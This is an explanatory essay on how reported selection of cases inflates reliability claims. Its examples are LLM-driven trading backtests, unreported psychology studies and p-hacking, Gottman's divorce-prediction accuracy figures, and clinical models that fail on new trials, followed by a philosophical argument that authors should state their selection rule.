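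### Trading systems built on language models

Some researchers now use language models to make trading decisions or write strategies. A program that proposes and tests strategies in a loop can run a hundred trials before anyone looks at a result. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers in this field, 75 of which included a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the coding rules and five hypotheses before coding the papers.

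Of the 75 papers, 39 did not discuss how many strategies the authors had tried, six mentioned the issue without giving a number, 23 gave a count, and seven (9 per cent) reported a result adjusted for multiple trials. Zhang had predicted that fewer than 10 per cent would give a count or an adjusted result, but 40 per cent did.

Of the 23 papers that gave a count, 13 counted repeated runs of one version, usually three to five, with different random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices). Repeated runs show how much the result varies, but not how many other versions were tried. Only ten papers counted the candidates or configurations searched, which is the number used to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. Adding the seven papers with adjusted results makes 17, or 23 per cent. Zhang separated the two kinds of count after seeing the data and labels the distinction exploratory.

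The missing counts matter more when tests are short. The median test period was 12 months, and 18 papers used six months or less. Among the 13 papers that gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. Over one year, the best of about 25 worthless strategies would be expected to reach that ratio by chance. This doesn't show that any of the 13 results came from luck, and some of those papers may have used longer periods.

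The audit has limits. The 91 papers came from one curated collection, language models did the coding, and Zhang sells research tools in this area. A script confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the paper it was attributed to, and a second round of coding on 18 papers matched the first on the treatment of trials in 89 per cent of cases.

Zhang cites work by Li, Kim and colleagues, who re-ran strategies like the published ones over a longer period of two decades and on more than a hundred securities, and found that most of the reported advantage disappeared. Much of that period came before the models were trained, so any knowledge they had of past prices should have helped them.

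Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation*, built a system that records every trial automatically. A language model, GPT-4.1, proposed 100 strategies for large American shares, of which 99 were valid. Three reference strategies brought the total to 102 trials. The system tested the strategies on prices from 2017 to 2021 and kept 2022 to 2025 for a final check. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, and the deflated score was 0.86, short of 0.95. In the final check, the best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it earned 4.7 per cent over four years while the equal holding earned 40.8 per cent.

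Gencay then repeated a smaller search five times, with 18 trials in each. All five winners made money in the final check, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none had a deflated score above 0.29. They may have had some real value, or they may have just risen with the market, since holding all the shares gave a ratio of 0.60. Four years of data is too little to tell which. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to be clearly distinguishable from zero, even before adjusting for the search.

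Even a complete ledger covers only the trials made inside the system. Gencay also tested his own trading strategy and counted it as a single trial because its rules were fixed before the study, so the count left out any versions he had tried while developing it. The strategy earned 34 per cent on gold between 2007 and 2016, then lost 13 per cent over the next nine years, while gold returned 257 per cent.

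Another of Gencay's experiments shows that these corrections cannot detect when a strategy uses future information. He gave a strategy the next day's returns, which no trader could have known. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the final check, and its deflated score was 1.00. It also passed a second test, which repeatedly picks the best strategy on half of the data and checks how it ranks on the other half. Both tests compare results with what luck would produce, but this strategy did well because it had the next day's returns. It kept its advantage in the final check because it had those returns there too.

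Anyone would be suspicious of a ratio of 34.7. But a smaller leak, such as a company report entered in the data a day before its release, might raise a ratio from 0.5 to 1.5, which a reader could easily mistake for skill. Zhang found 51 papers in which the test period might overlap with the data used to train the model, and 50 of them did not control for it. Software differences can also matter. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still show materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

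## Psychology: unreported results and predictions scored on their own data

Experimental psychologists rarely publish a hit rate for a theory, but readers infer one from how many published experiments came out as the theory predicted. That rate has the same weakness as the best of many backtests, because researchers chose which experiments to write up, which measures to mention and which analysis to print, often after seeing the results. Other psychologists publish accuracy figures for formulas that forecast divorce or recovery from illness, and some have tested a formula on the same couples or patients they used to build it.

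### Studies left in the file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem of unreported results in 1979, in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*. He described an extreme case in which researchers test many effects that don't exist, journals publish only the 5 per cent of tests that reach significance by chance, and the other 95 per cent stay in file drawers. Nobody can count the filed studies, so Rosenthal asked how many there would have to be to make the combined result of all the studies non-significant.

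His method turns each result into a Z score, the number of standard errors by which it exceeds zero. To combine *K* studies, an analyst adds their scores and divides by √*K*, and the total is significant if it passes 1.645. Filed studies that average zero add nothing to the sum but increase the count, so the number needed to drag the total down to the threshold is

filed studies needed = (sum of published Z scores)<sup>2</sup> / 1.645<sup>2</sup> − *K*

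In 1978 Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin reviewed 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another's behaviour. It would have taken 65,122 unreported studies averaging no effect to make the combined result statistically non-significant. It seems unlikely that psychologists had abandoned that many experiments on one subject, so the effect looked safe from unreported results.

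But filed studies don't average zero if journals have published the ones with the highest scores. Suppose researchers run 2,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, and journals publish the 100 that pass the threshold. The average Z score of those 100 will be about 2.06, and the formula will estimate that about 15,600 filed studies would be needed to cancel them. Only 1,900 were filed, but because the top 5 per cent are missing, their average is about −0.11, which is enough to bring the sum for all 2,000 studies to zero. The formula can therefore make a non-existent effect look safe by a wide margin.

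A better approach is to examine a group of studies with a complete record. Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review, so outsiders can list every study it ran and see which ones were published. In 2014 Annie Franco and two co-authors reported that experiments with null results, meaning no significant effect, were 40 percentage points less likely to be published and 60 points less likely to be written up at all. Researchers were therefore doing much of the selection before any editor saw a manuscript.

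A journal that offers registered reports accepts a paper for its question and planned methods, before anyone knows the results, and publishes it however the study turns out. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. It found reported support for that hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

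If the hypotheses in ordinary papers were also right 44 per cent of the time, and missing failures explained the whole gap, then by the odds formula given earlier, successes were about 30 times as likely as failures to be published. That figure is probably too high, because the hypotheses in registered reports may have been less likely to be right. Many early registered reports repeated experiments whose results people already doubted, and researchers testing an unlikely hypothesis have more reason to seek a guarantee of publication.

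Even so, it is hard to see how 96 per cent could arise without some selection, because small experiments often miss real effects. With 20 people in each of two groups, a real difference of half a standard deviation reaches significance only about one time in three.

### Measures and conditions missing from published papers

An author can also publish a study and leave part of it out. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016) checked for this in *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* using the TESS archive, which makes the original questionnaires and data public. For each of the 32 psychology studies in the archive that had appeared in print by September 2014, they compared the questionnaire with the published paper. They counted the experimental conditions (the different treatments that groups of participants received) and the outcome measures (the questions asked afterwards that the treatment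 might have affected).

| | In the questionnaire (average) | In the paper (average) | Papers that left some out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental conditions | 2.5 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Outcome measures | 15.4 | 10.4 | 72% |

Only eight of the 32 papers mentioned every condition and measure. For 17 studies, Franco and colleagues ran the tests missing from the papers. About two-thirds of the reported tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about a quarter of the unreported ones, and the reported effects were roughly twice as large.

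If these 17 studies reported about two-thirds of their measures, as the average paper did, around 53 per cent of all their tests would have been significant, compared with 67 per cent of the reported tests. This inflation is much smaller than in the comparison with registered reports. One reason may be that all 32 studies had been published, so many of the weakest studies had already been left out.

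The 32 papers may have left out results that nobody had looked at. The researchers may have reported the measures they cared about most, which could also be the ones the treatment was most likely to affect. They would then have selected measures by a feature they could see before looking at the results. Franco and colleagues admit that they can't be certain anyone ran the missing tests. But TESS limits how many questions a researcher can ask, so few researchers would have included measures that didn't matter to them.

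Researchers report fewer omissions when asked about their own papers. LeBel, Ratliff and Smith (2013) asked the researchers behind 378 articles in four leading psychology journals whether they had fully described their methods, and about half replied. Of those whose answers the study tabulated, 88 per cent said they had reported all their conditions, 55 per cent said they had reported all their measures, and 11 per cent said they had fully explained how they settled the sample size. The share who said they had reported all their measures ranged from 20 per cent at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* to 87 per cent at a journal of memory research.

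The corresponding figures from TESS are 59 per cent for conditions and 28 per cent for measures. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because survey experiments carry many questions, which makes omissions more likely. LeBel and colleagues also heard only from authors who chose to answer, and those with omissions to hide had less reason to reply.

### Choosing the analysis afterwards

Even an author who reports every measure can still choose among many ways to analyse them. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated how that freedom affects the false-positive rate by simulating 15,000 experiments in which a treatment had no effect. Each began with two groups of 20 people whose scores came from the same bell-shaped distribution. An experiment counted as a success if any of several analyses gave a *p*-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme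 when there is no effect) below 0.05.

| What the researcher was free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two related measures separately, and their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test failed | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
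| The choices of measure and sample size together | 14.4% |
| Those two choices and the adjustment for gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of these choices alone raises the false-positive rate above 13 per cent, but together they raise it to 61 per cent because the researcher can combine their options. Three ways of scoring the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing conditions allow up to 72 analyses of one experiment. Many of the 72 give similar answers, so they raise the rate about as much as 18 independent tests would. Even when Simmons and colleagues required a *p*-value below 0.01, a researcher who used all four choices still got a false positive 21.5 per cent of the time.

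They also considered a researcher who checks the results repeatedly while collecting data. If she starts with ten people per group, tests after every additional person per group and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group, she will find a false effect 22 per cent of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at interim results. The right *p*-value depends on the plan for stopping, as it did for the forecaster who may have stopped at her third miss, and the ordinary *p*-value assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

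To show that none of this requires fraud, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment. They reported that they had asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental called "Kalimba", and then to give their date of birth and their father's age. After an adjustment for the father's age, the students who heard the Beatles averaged 20.1 years old and those who heard "Kalimba" 21.5, with a *p*-value of 0.040. A song can't change anyone's date of birth. The students who heard the Beatles happened to be a little younger, and the analysis made that chance difference statistically significant.

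Simmons and colleagues then printed the full account. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. They had also asked ten other questions, including the square root of 100 and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award. They checked the results after roughly every ten participants and had no rule for when to stop testing. Without the adjustment for the father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the *p*-value rose to 0.33. The short version met the reporting standards of the time, and every sentence in it was true.

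Omissions like these also occur in published work. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) quotes from the Dutch investigation of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who confessed to decades of fabricating data. The investigators found questionable methods even in studies he had not fabricated. In one experiment, the data included four of the six items on a standard questionnaire, with no mention of the other two. In another, a different two items from the same questionnaire were missing.

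Nelson and colleagues call this kind of selective analysis "p-hacking" and argue that it matters far more than the file drawer. Psychologists had known for decades that most experiments were too small to succeed often, yet nearly all published experiments did succeed. Rosenthal's explanation was that researchers left their failures unpublished in file drawers. Nelson and colleagues think this unrealistic because it assumes that a researcher whose first analysis fails gives up and starts a new study. They say most failed studies are published, "masquerading as successes".

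Someone who wants nine significant results for effects that don't exist would have to run about 180 studies at the nominal rate of 5 per cent, but only about 15 at the simulated rate of 61 per cent. Few laboratories could abandon 171 studies, but hardly anyone would notice six. The higher rate also explains why researchers kept using small samples for so long. Their small studies kept producing significant results, so they had no reason to believe the statisticians who told them to recruit more people.

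The TESS figures are evidence against the strong version of the claim, because researchers in that programme never wrote up a great many null results. But in TESS experiments an outside programme fixes the questionnaire and collects the data, so the researcher can't add ten people and test again. When analysts have less freedom, more null results stay null and go unreported. Unreported results and flexible analysis probably both contribute, in proportions that differ between kinds of research.

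Simmons and colleagues proposed a short list of things authors should have to disclose, and many psychologists have since taken up preregistration, a dated public plan for a study. Nelson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that practice in the field had improved dramatically. Hardwicke and colleagues (2024) found that the literature of 2022 was moderately more transparent than that of 2017, but described transparency as still widely neglected.

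### Predicting divorce

John Gottman, a psychologist at the University of Washington, made one of the best-known reliability claims in psychology. His team filmed married couples discussing a disagreement, coded their words, tone and facial expressions, and checked years later which couples had divorced. Slate's *Can You Really Predict the Success of a Marriage in 15 Minutes* (2010) lists reported accuracies of 83 per cent for a 1998 study and 91 per cent for a later analysis of only five minutes of tape. The University of Washington's *UW researchers can predict newlywed divorce, marital stability with 87 percent accuracy* (2000) gives 87 per cent for another group of newlyweds and 94 per cent for a 1992 study, both based on interviews about the couples' marriages.

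Most couples don't divorce within a few years, so guessing that each couple will stay together is usually right. The last column below gives the score for that guess.

| Study | Couples | Divorced | Reported accuracy | Guessing that nobody divorces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, couples with a small child | 56 | 7 | 94% | 87.5% |
| 1998, newlyweds | 57 | 17 | 83% | 70% |
| 2000, newlyweds | 95 | 16 | 87% | 83% |

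An accuracy of 87 per cent on 95 couples means about 12 mistakes, while guessing that every couple would stay married would produce 16. The figure is therefore far less impressive than it sounds. The comparison is a little unfair to Gottman, though, because that guess never identifies a divorce, and an equation that identifies some of them is more informative.

The Gottman Institute, which offers couples therapy based on the research, gives the 94 per cent figure more exactly as 93.6 per cent. No whole number of couples out of 56 produces that percentage, but 44 out of 47 does. The score may therefore leave out nine of the couples, perhaps because their data were incomplete, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether those nine were easy or hard to predict.

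The 1998 sample was also selected. Gottman and his colleagues had followed 130 newlywed couples, of whom 17 divorced. They compared those 17 with the 20 happiest and the 20 unhappiest couples who stayed together, a sample of 57, and left out the 73 in between. Comparing extremes is a reasonable way to look for behaviour that matters, but it gives a misleading measure of accuracy. It removes many of the couples whose future is hardest to predict and raises the share of divorces from 13 to 30 per cent. The researchers could choose the three groups only after they knew how the marriages had gone.

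According to Slate, the analysis also reversed the usual order of prediction. Gottman already knew which of the 57 couples had divorced when he entered their status and coded behaviour into a computer, which then found the equation that best separated the divorced, the happy and the unhappy. Slate adds that he never applied any of these equations to a fresh sample, and that each paper used a new one.

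An equation fitted this way can look accurate even if the measurements are useless. Suppose someone labels 56 couples "divorced" or "married" by tossing a coin for each, and has 27 unrelated measurements of every couple, such as shoe sizes and house numbers. A theorem by the engineer Thomas Cover implies an even chance that some weighted sum of those measurements, with a suitable cut-off, will sort all 56 couples correctly. The same equation would do no better than chance on another 56 couples. A laboratory that codes speech, faces and heart rates has many measurements to choose from, and those it tried and dropped count toward the total. The published equations probably aren't pure noise, but nobody can tell how much of their accuracy is noise without testing them on new couples.

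Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep made this case in a 2001 article on the hazards of predicting divorce without cross-validation, which means building an equation on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. They did this with a sample of couples from a national survey, and the equation did much worse on the couples it wasn't built on. In an interview with Slate, Heyman compared Gottman's claim to forecasting every individual stock with over 90 per cent accuracy, which is much harder than forecasting the market as a whole.

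They also stressed the base rate, which affects how often a couple that the equation flags will divorce. In Slate's example, 160 of 1,000 couples divorce within three to six years. If the equation misses a fifth of the divorces and wrongly flags a fifth of the lasting marriages, it flags 128 couples who will divorce and 168 who won't, so only 43 per cent of the flagged couples will divorce.

Slate assumed those error rates from a claimed accuracy of about 80 per cent, because Gottman's reports didn't give them. At the same rates, 63 per cent of the warnings would be right among the 57 couples in the 1998 study, simply because that sample contained so many divorces. In the general population, an equation that catches 80 per cent of divorces would have to flag fewer than 2 per cent of lasting marriages for nine in ten of its warnings to be right.

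### The Gottman Institute's reply

The Institute answers some of these criticisms in its *Research FAQ*. It says that six of Gottman's seven studies of divorce were "predictive" and that only the first, from 1980, was an after-the-fact search through the data. In the other six, it says, he began with a hypothesis about what leads to divorce, predicted which couples would divorce, followed them for a set time and then checked his predictions.

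One of the papers the Institute cites in this passage doesn't fit the description. In *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), Gottman and Robert Levenson describe their model as "post hoc", put the word "predict" in quotation marks and call the analyses exploratory. The model relates volatile, unregulated emotion, both positive and negative, to early divorce and a neutral emotional style to later divorce. They fitted it only to the 21 couples, out of 79, who had divorced within 14 years, so it can't predict whether a couple will divorce.

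Joseph (2002) made a bolder claim to the public in *Predicting Which Marriages Will Fail*, an article for the University of Washington, writing that the two men could predict both which couples would divorce and when.

An earlier paper supports the Institute somewhat better. For *Marital processes predictive of later dissolution* (1992), Gottman and Levenson studied 73 couples in 1983 and again in 1987. They divided the couples into two groups using a single variable derived from a theory of marriage, then compared how the groups fared. This left much less room for fitting than a free choice among dozens of variables. But the comparison tested whether the two groups differed on average, so it does not support a claim of 90 per cent accuracy about individual couples.

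Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "prediction." In the Gottman Institute's history of the research, Gottman explains that prediction in psychology means being able to predict important outcomes from observed patterns. Many psychologists likewise use the word for any statistical link between an earlier measurement and a later event, even if they discover the link after the event. Citing Heyman and Slep, *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* applies a stricter meaning to the whole field and says that none of the studies predicted outcomes before they were known.

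The Institute also argues that the results can't be due to luck. It asks readers to imagine an urn with 130 white balls for couples who stayed married and 17 red ones for couples who divorced, and says that the chance of sorting them blindly with 90 per cent accuracy is about one in ten billion billion. Yet someone who calls every ball white will be right 88 per cent of the time. On 147 balls, 90 per cent accuracy is about two more correct calls than that. (The urn seems to treat the whole group of 130 newlyweds as the ones who stayed married. With 113 white balls, calling everything white scores 87 per cent.)

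The Institute adds that the chance of blindly picking out all seven divorced couples among the 56 in the 1992 study is about four in a billion. This is a better argument, since someone who guesses that nobody will divorce would pick out none of them. It would be overwhelming if Gottman had named the seven couples in advance. But those odds don't apply to an equation chosen, once the outcomes were known, because it separated the divorced couples from the rest.

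The Institute says that other groups have repeated the findings, and names Rand Conger's team at Iowa State University. Repeated links between contempt or hostility and later divorce are good evidence that such behaviour matters, but they don't show that any one equation stays accurate on new couples. To test that, somebody would have to apply a published equation, with its weights and cut-off unchanged, to couples whose data were not used to build it. Gottman's team had an opportunity to do this in 2000, when it studied 95 newlyweds with the kind of interview it had used in 1992.

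The Institute's most careful claim is that Gottman can tell a couple that they are behaving like the couples who divorced in his 1992 study. This identifies the sample without predicting the couple's future. A reader who knows that seven couples in that study divorced can decide how much weight to give the claim.

### Clinical models that fail in the next trial

Cross-validation would have removed much of the doubt about the divorce equations, but it doesn't correct for how a study selects its participants. The cases used to build and score the model still come from one study, with one set of recruiters, clinics and admission rules. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues measured how much this matters for models that predict which patients with schizophrenia will improve on antipsychotic drugs.

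They used five international clinical trials, all run by one drug company and chosen because they were alike. Every patient had the same diagnosis, and every trial used the same symptom scale and recorded results after four weeks. Of 1,962 patients, 1,513 had the data the team needed. For each trial, the team built a model that used up to 217 facts about a patient at the start, such as age, psychiatric history, symptom scores and blood tests, to predict whether the patient would meet a standard definition of remission.

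Chekroud and colleagues tested the models in four ways and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model correctly identifies. This measure accounts for the base rate. In one of the clinical trials, 30 per cent of patients met the definition of remission, so predicting that nobody would remit would give a plain accuracy of 70 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin.

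| Patients on whom the team scored the model | Average balanced accuracy | Scores significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients it was built on | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same clinical trial (cross-validation) | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different clinical trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one clinical trial, after building on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

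For cross-validation, the team randomly divided each clinical trial's patients into ten parts, built the model on nine and scored it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been scored. They ran the whole procedure ten times, with a new random division each time. Apparent accuracy above chance fell from 22 points to 10 under cross-validation, and the remaining 10 points fell by more than half when the patients came from elsewhere.

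A team with data from only one of the five clinical trials would not have seen that last drop. It could have followed the usual standards and published a cross-validated score of up to 67 per cent, the best of the five. That score would have been a fair estimate for more patients recruited in the same way, but a doctor reading it would want to know how well the model predicts outcomes for patients in her own clinic.

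Chekroud and colleagues took precautions against selecting which results to report. They registered the design in August 2016, five months before they gained access to the data, and filed minor changes in 2023. They repeated the tests with three other definitions of improvement and with a different kind of model, and found the same pattern. The three pairs of clinical trials in which a model transferred from one trial to the other all involved adults, but this was not consistently the case under the other definitions.

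They offer several reasons why the models failed to transfer. The patients differed, even though they shared a diagnosis. In the clinical trial of people in their first episode of illness, 47 per cent met the definition of remission, compared with 24 per cent in the trial of older adults. The data may also have lacked relevant information, since they included nothing about patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run, which a model can't learn from a single trial because they are the same for every patient in it. Pooling four trials should have helped with that but didn't, though four is a small number for learning how trials differ.

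The result covers one illness, one family of drugs and fairly simple models, so it doesn't show that clinical prediction always fails. Because the team chose the five for their similarity, ordinary clinics would probably have been an even harder test. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud said that the novelty of models built on small samples had generated more enthusiasm than the models warranted.

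He and his colleagues recommend scepticism about any model that nobody has tested on an independent sample. Where no second study exists, they suggest the easier test of building the model on a clinic's past patients and scoring it on those who arrive later. This test can show that a model works in that clinic, but the model may still fail in another.

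## The argument for stating the selection rule, premise by premise

Forecasters, fund managers, strategy designers and psychologists all have the same reason to say how they chose the cases they report. The argument has five premises:

1. A reliability claim invites readers to expect similar results on new cases.
2. What the reported cases show about new ones depends on the selection rule.
3. Readers usually cannot work out the rule from the reported cases.
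4. Authors know the rule and can state it cheaply.
5. An author's silence about the rule does not by itself warn readers.

Authors who make reliability claims should therefore state the selection rule. This conclusion also depends on the ordinary principle of fairness that people who ask others to rely on a claim ought to supply the information needed to judge it when doing so takes little effort. Hardly anyone rejects that principle, so critics have to dispute the premises.

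"Right nine times out of ten" in an advertisement invites readers to expect similar accuracy in future, even if its promoter says it only describes the past. Researchers are more open about why they publish such figures. In lecture notes on machine learning, Murray and Onken (2019) explain that the final score on held-back data is meant to show how well a model is likely to do on future data, and they add that researchers should not try many alternatives on those data. An author who wants to make a purely historical claim can word it that way, as the Gottman Institute does when it compares a couple with the couples who divorced in the 1992 study.

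### Whether a model's history matters

A more serious objection is that the way an author selects the reported cases doesn't change how accurate the model is. That is true. A formula that is right 70 per cent of the time doesn't get worse when its author leaves the misses out of a brochure. But the selection rule affects what a reader who has only the brochure can infer about the formula.

Some philosophers have gone further and argued that a theory's history makes no difference even to the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how William Whewell, in the nineteenth century, gave theories special credit for predicting facts nobody had yet observed. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether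 imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, which deserves the credit. If the hypothesis was only a guess, he thought, proposing it first adds nothing.

The American philosopher Charles Peirce had already taken the other side in *A Theory of Probable Inference* (1883), arguing that a researcher must decide which property to look for before examining the sample. To show why, he took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45, and looked for something the ages had in common. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. If all ages from 10 to 99 were equally likely, five random poets would share that property only about once in 150 tries. Peirce found two more such properties and said there was no reason to expect any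 of them in the next poet.

Every sample is unusual in countless ways, so anyone who searches one long enough will find something striking. Peirce repeats the lesson in *Reasoning from Samples* with five eminent people picked from fixed pages of an index. Three of the four whose birth years are known were born in a year ending in zero, compared with one in ten people generally. A forecaster can do the same by looking through 400 of her own forecasts and noticing that she was right nine times out of ten on elections in island countries. She has then chosen the claim to suit the cases, which misleads readers just as choosing cases to suit the claim does.

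Peirce's real example was a chemical law proposed by Lyon Playfair. Carbon has an atomic weight of 12, and its three forms have specific gravities (densities relative to water) of 3.48, 2.29 and 1.88, which are close to the square root, cube root and fourth root of 12. Playfair thought other elements might follow the same pattern. But to make silicon fit, he had to take a root of half its atomic weight, and boron needed another adjustment. Peirce counted neither, because Playfair had changed the formula after seeing the numbers. That left eight specific gravities for which the law was fixed in advance, and it held for four. Peirce then matched the elements' specific gravities with the atomic weights of the wrong elements, and concluded that Playfair's law fitted no more often than it would by chance.

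He also allowed for exceptions. The probable error is only about five times as large when looking for 1,000 properties fixed in advance as when looking for one, so 25 times as many cases give an equally safe conclusion. Since few properties are striking enough for anyone to notice, he thought failing to choose in advance was a minor fault when the sample was very large. This exception applies to searching for patterns in a fair sample, not to dropping misses from the sample.

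Later philosophers tried to explain what a successful prediction adds. In an example from Patrick Maher, two people hold the same forecast of 100 coin flips. One wrote it down before the first flip and has been right 99 times. The other watched 99 flips, copied them out and added a guess for the last one. Most people would trust the first person's call on the last flip far more. Luck produces 99 correct calls once in 2<sup>99</sup> tries, so she probably has a method that works. The evidence for this is her record rather than the forecast itself, and the record is good evidence only if nobody picked her out of an enormous crowd of guessers, as the publisher of the stock-tip letters in effect picked his last reader.

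Roger White's 2003 version compares a theorist to an archer. A theory might fit the known facts because the theorist built it to fit them, or because her way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth. The fit is evidence that her aim is good if we know she didn't build the theory to fit, but if we know she did, that already explains the fit and we learn nothing about her aim. White thinks this holds even for experts who know all the evidence, because nobody can be certain how reliable their own instruments and methods are.

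Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the first 99 flips alternate between tails and heads. The person who copied them out now seems as trustworthy as the person who predicted them, since anyone can see the pattern. So whether the flips were predicted or copied matters less when a reader can see for herself why the forecast should hold.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the clearest account of when that is possible. They suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a defect only when the method doesn't guard against overfitting, which means matching the random noise in the data as well as the pattern. Their two characters are Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers on all of it. One way to compare the results is a score devised by the statistician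 Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose Annie's equation has 12 parameters and a log probability of −40, so its score is −52. Penny's has three parameters and a log probability of −45, so its score is −48. Penny's equation should predict new data better, although it fits the existing data worse. A reader who has both equations and the data can calculate these scores, so it makes no difference which woman saw the data first. But if the reader doesn't know the equations or how they were made, Penny's successful prediction is evidence that her equation would have the better score.

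People who read reliability claims are usually in that second position. A bank's client sees the backtest of one strategy but not the versions the bank discarded. Even a reader who has the winning equation can count only its parameters, so the score will be too favorable if the author tried fifty equations and published one. The history of what was tried is therefore evidence about overfitting, and readers need it more when they are less able to inspect the model.

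Dellsén (2021) makes a different argument in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*. A researcher who already had the data when she formed her hypothesis is less likely to have manipulated or fabricated them, so in that respect a fitted theory has an advantage over a successful prediction. To apply this argument, a reader still needs to know whether the data came before the hypothesis.

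*State of the field*, a review of this debate, discusses a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted results that she had only fitted. It quotes Gardner's 1982 judgement that such a lie would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". The comparison makes sense only if a prediction gives a theory support that a fit doesn't.

### Trying the model on new cases

Readers have little need for the selection rule when they can easily test the model themselves. Suppose a free program forecasts every day whether it will rain tomorrow. A user can score 20 forecasts in three weeks. If the program's true accuracy is 90 per cent, it has about a 96 per cent chance of getting at least 16 right. If its true accuracy is 60 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent.

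Testing is much slower when the events are rare. If a country holds a national election every four years, 20 of them take about 80 years. Smaller exaggerations also take more cases to detect. An author who is twice as likely to report a success as a failure can turn a true accuracy of 82 per cent into a reported 90, and telling those two figures apart about as reliably as in the rain example takes roughly 200 new forecasts. Testing a divorce equation on new couples means waiting several years for the marriages to fail or last. Gencay calculated that confirming a modest trading strategy can take about eleven years.

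Outsiders can't test some models. Banks don't give rivals the code for their strategies, and a consultant's model may need inputs that only the consultant's experts can supply. Even when testing is easy, a reader who sees a hundred advertised models has to decide which to try, and she will probably start with those with the highest reported success rates. If authors who drop the most failures report the highest rates, she will test the wrong models first.

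Anyone who tests the claim on new cases also needs to know which cases it covers. Commentators on Green's experiment said that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict, and Bueno de Mesquita said much the same of his model in reply to Achen. Either reply may be right. But if a promoter has never said what kinds of cases the 90 per cent figure came from, he can answer every failed test by saying that the new cases were of the wrong kind.

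Researchers can sometimes detect selection that nobody has disclosed. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy 2021) reviews the methods. Without selection, repeating published experiments should produce estimates that are higher than the originals about as often as lower. Estimates with larger standard errors should also be more spread out than precise ones, so if the imprecise studies in a literature all report large effects, those that found small effects are probably missing. By these tests, published research in many fields is heavily selected. Both tests need many results, so they can show that a field tends to publish its successes but not how one author chose ten forecasts.

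### Uncounted trials and secret records

The premise that authors know the selection rule and can state it with little effort is the easiest to attack, because many don't know it. A researcher who has worked on a strategy for two years may not know how many versions she tried. A pundit who lists his best calls may be relying on memory, and people remember some kinds of case more easily than others. Others, such as intelligence analysts and consultants with confidential clients, know the rule but have promised to keep the record secret.

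A researcher who has lost count of the trials can usually still give a minimum. Readers can put that number into the formulas for backtests, and because the threshold rises slowly with the count, a minimum is useful even if the true number is several times higher. If she can't give a minimum, she can say that she kept no record, so that readers know no correction is possible and can treat the backtest as an idea to investigate.

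A pundit who relies on memory can briefly say so, and can also say who chose the cases and whether that person knew the results at the time. These last two facts often matter more than an exact count of the forecasts. Ten forecasts picked by a colleague before any of the events happened are good evidence even if the full record had 400, but ten that the pundit picked afterwards may be worth very little.

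Peirce calculated how far a known bias can distort a reported share of hits. He imagined a way of sampling that makes each case in one half of the cases twice as likely to be drawn as each case in the other. If the share of hits in a large sample, *p*, is above two-thirds, the true share must lie between 1.5*p* − 0.5 and 0.75*p* + 0.25. If the reported share is 90 per cent, the true share is between 85 and 92.5 per cent. An author who says that she drew about twice as heavily on the recent half of her record has therefore told readers nearly everything they need, even without explaining individual cases.

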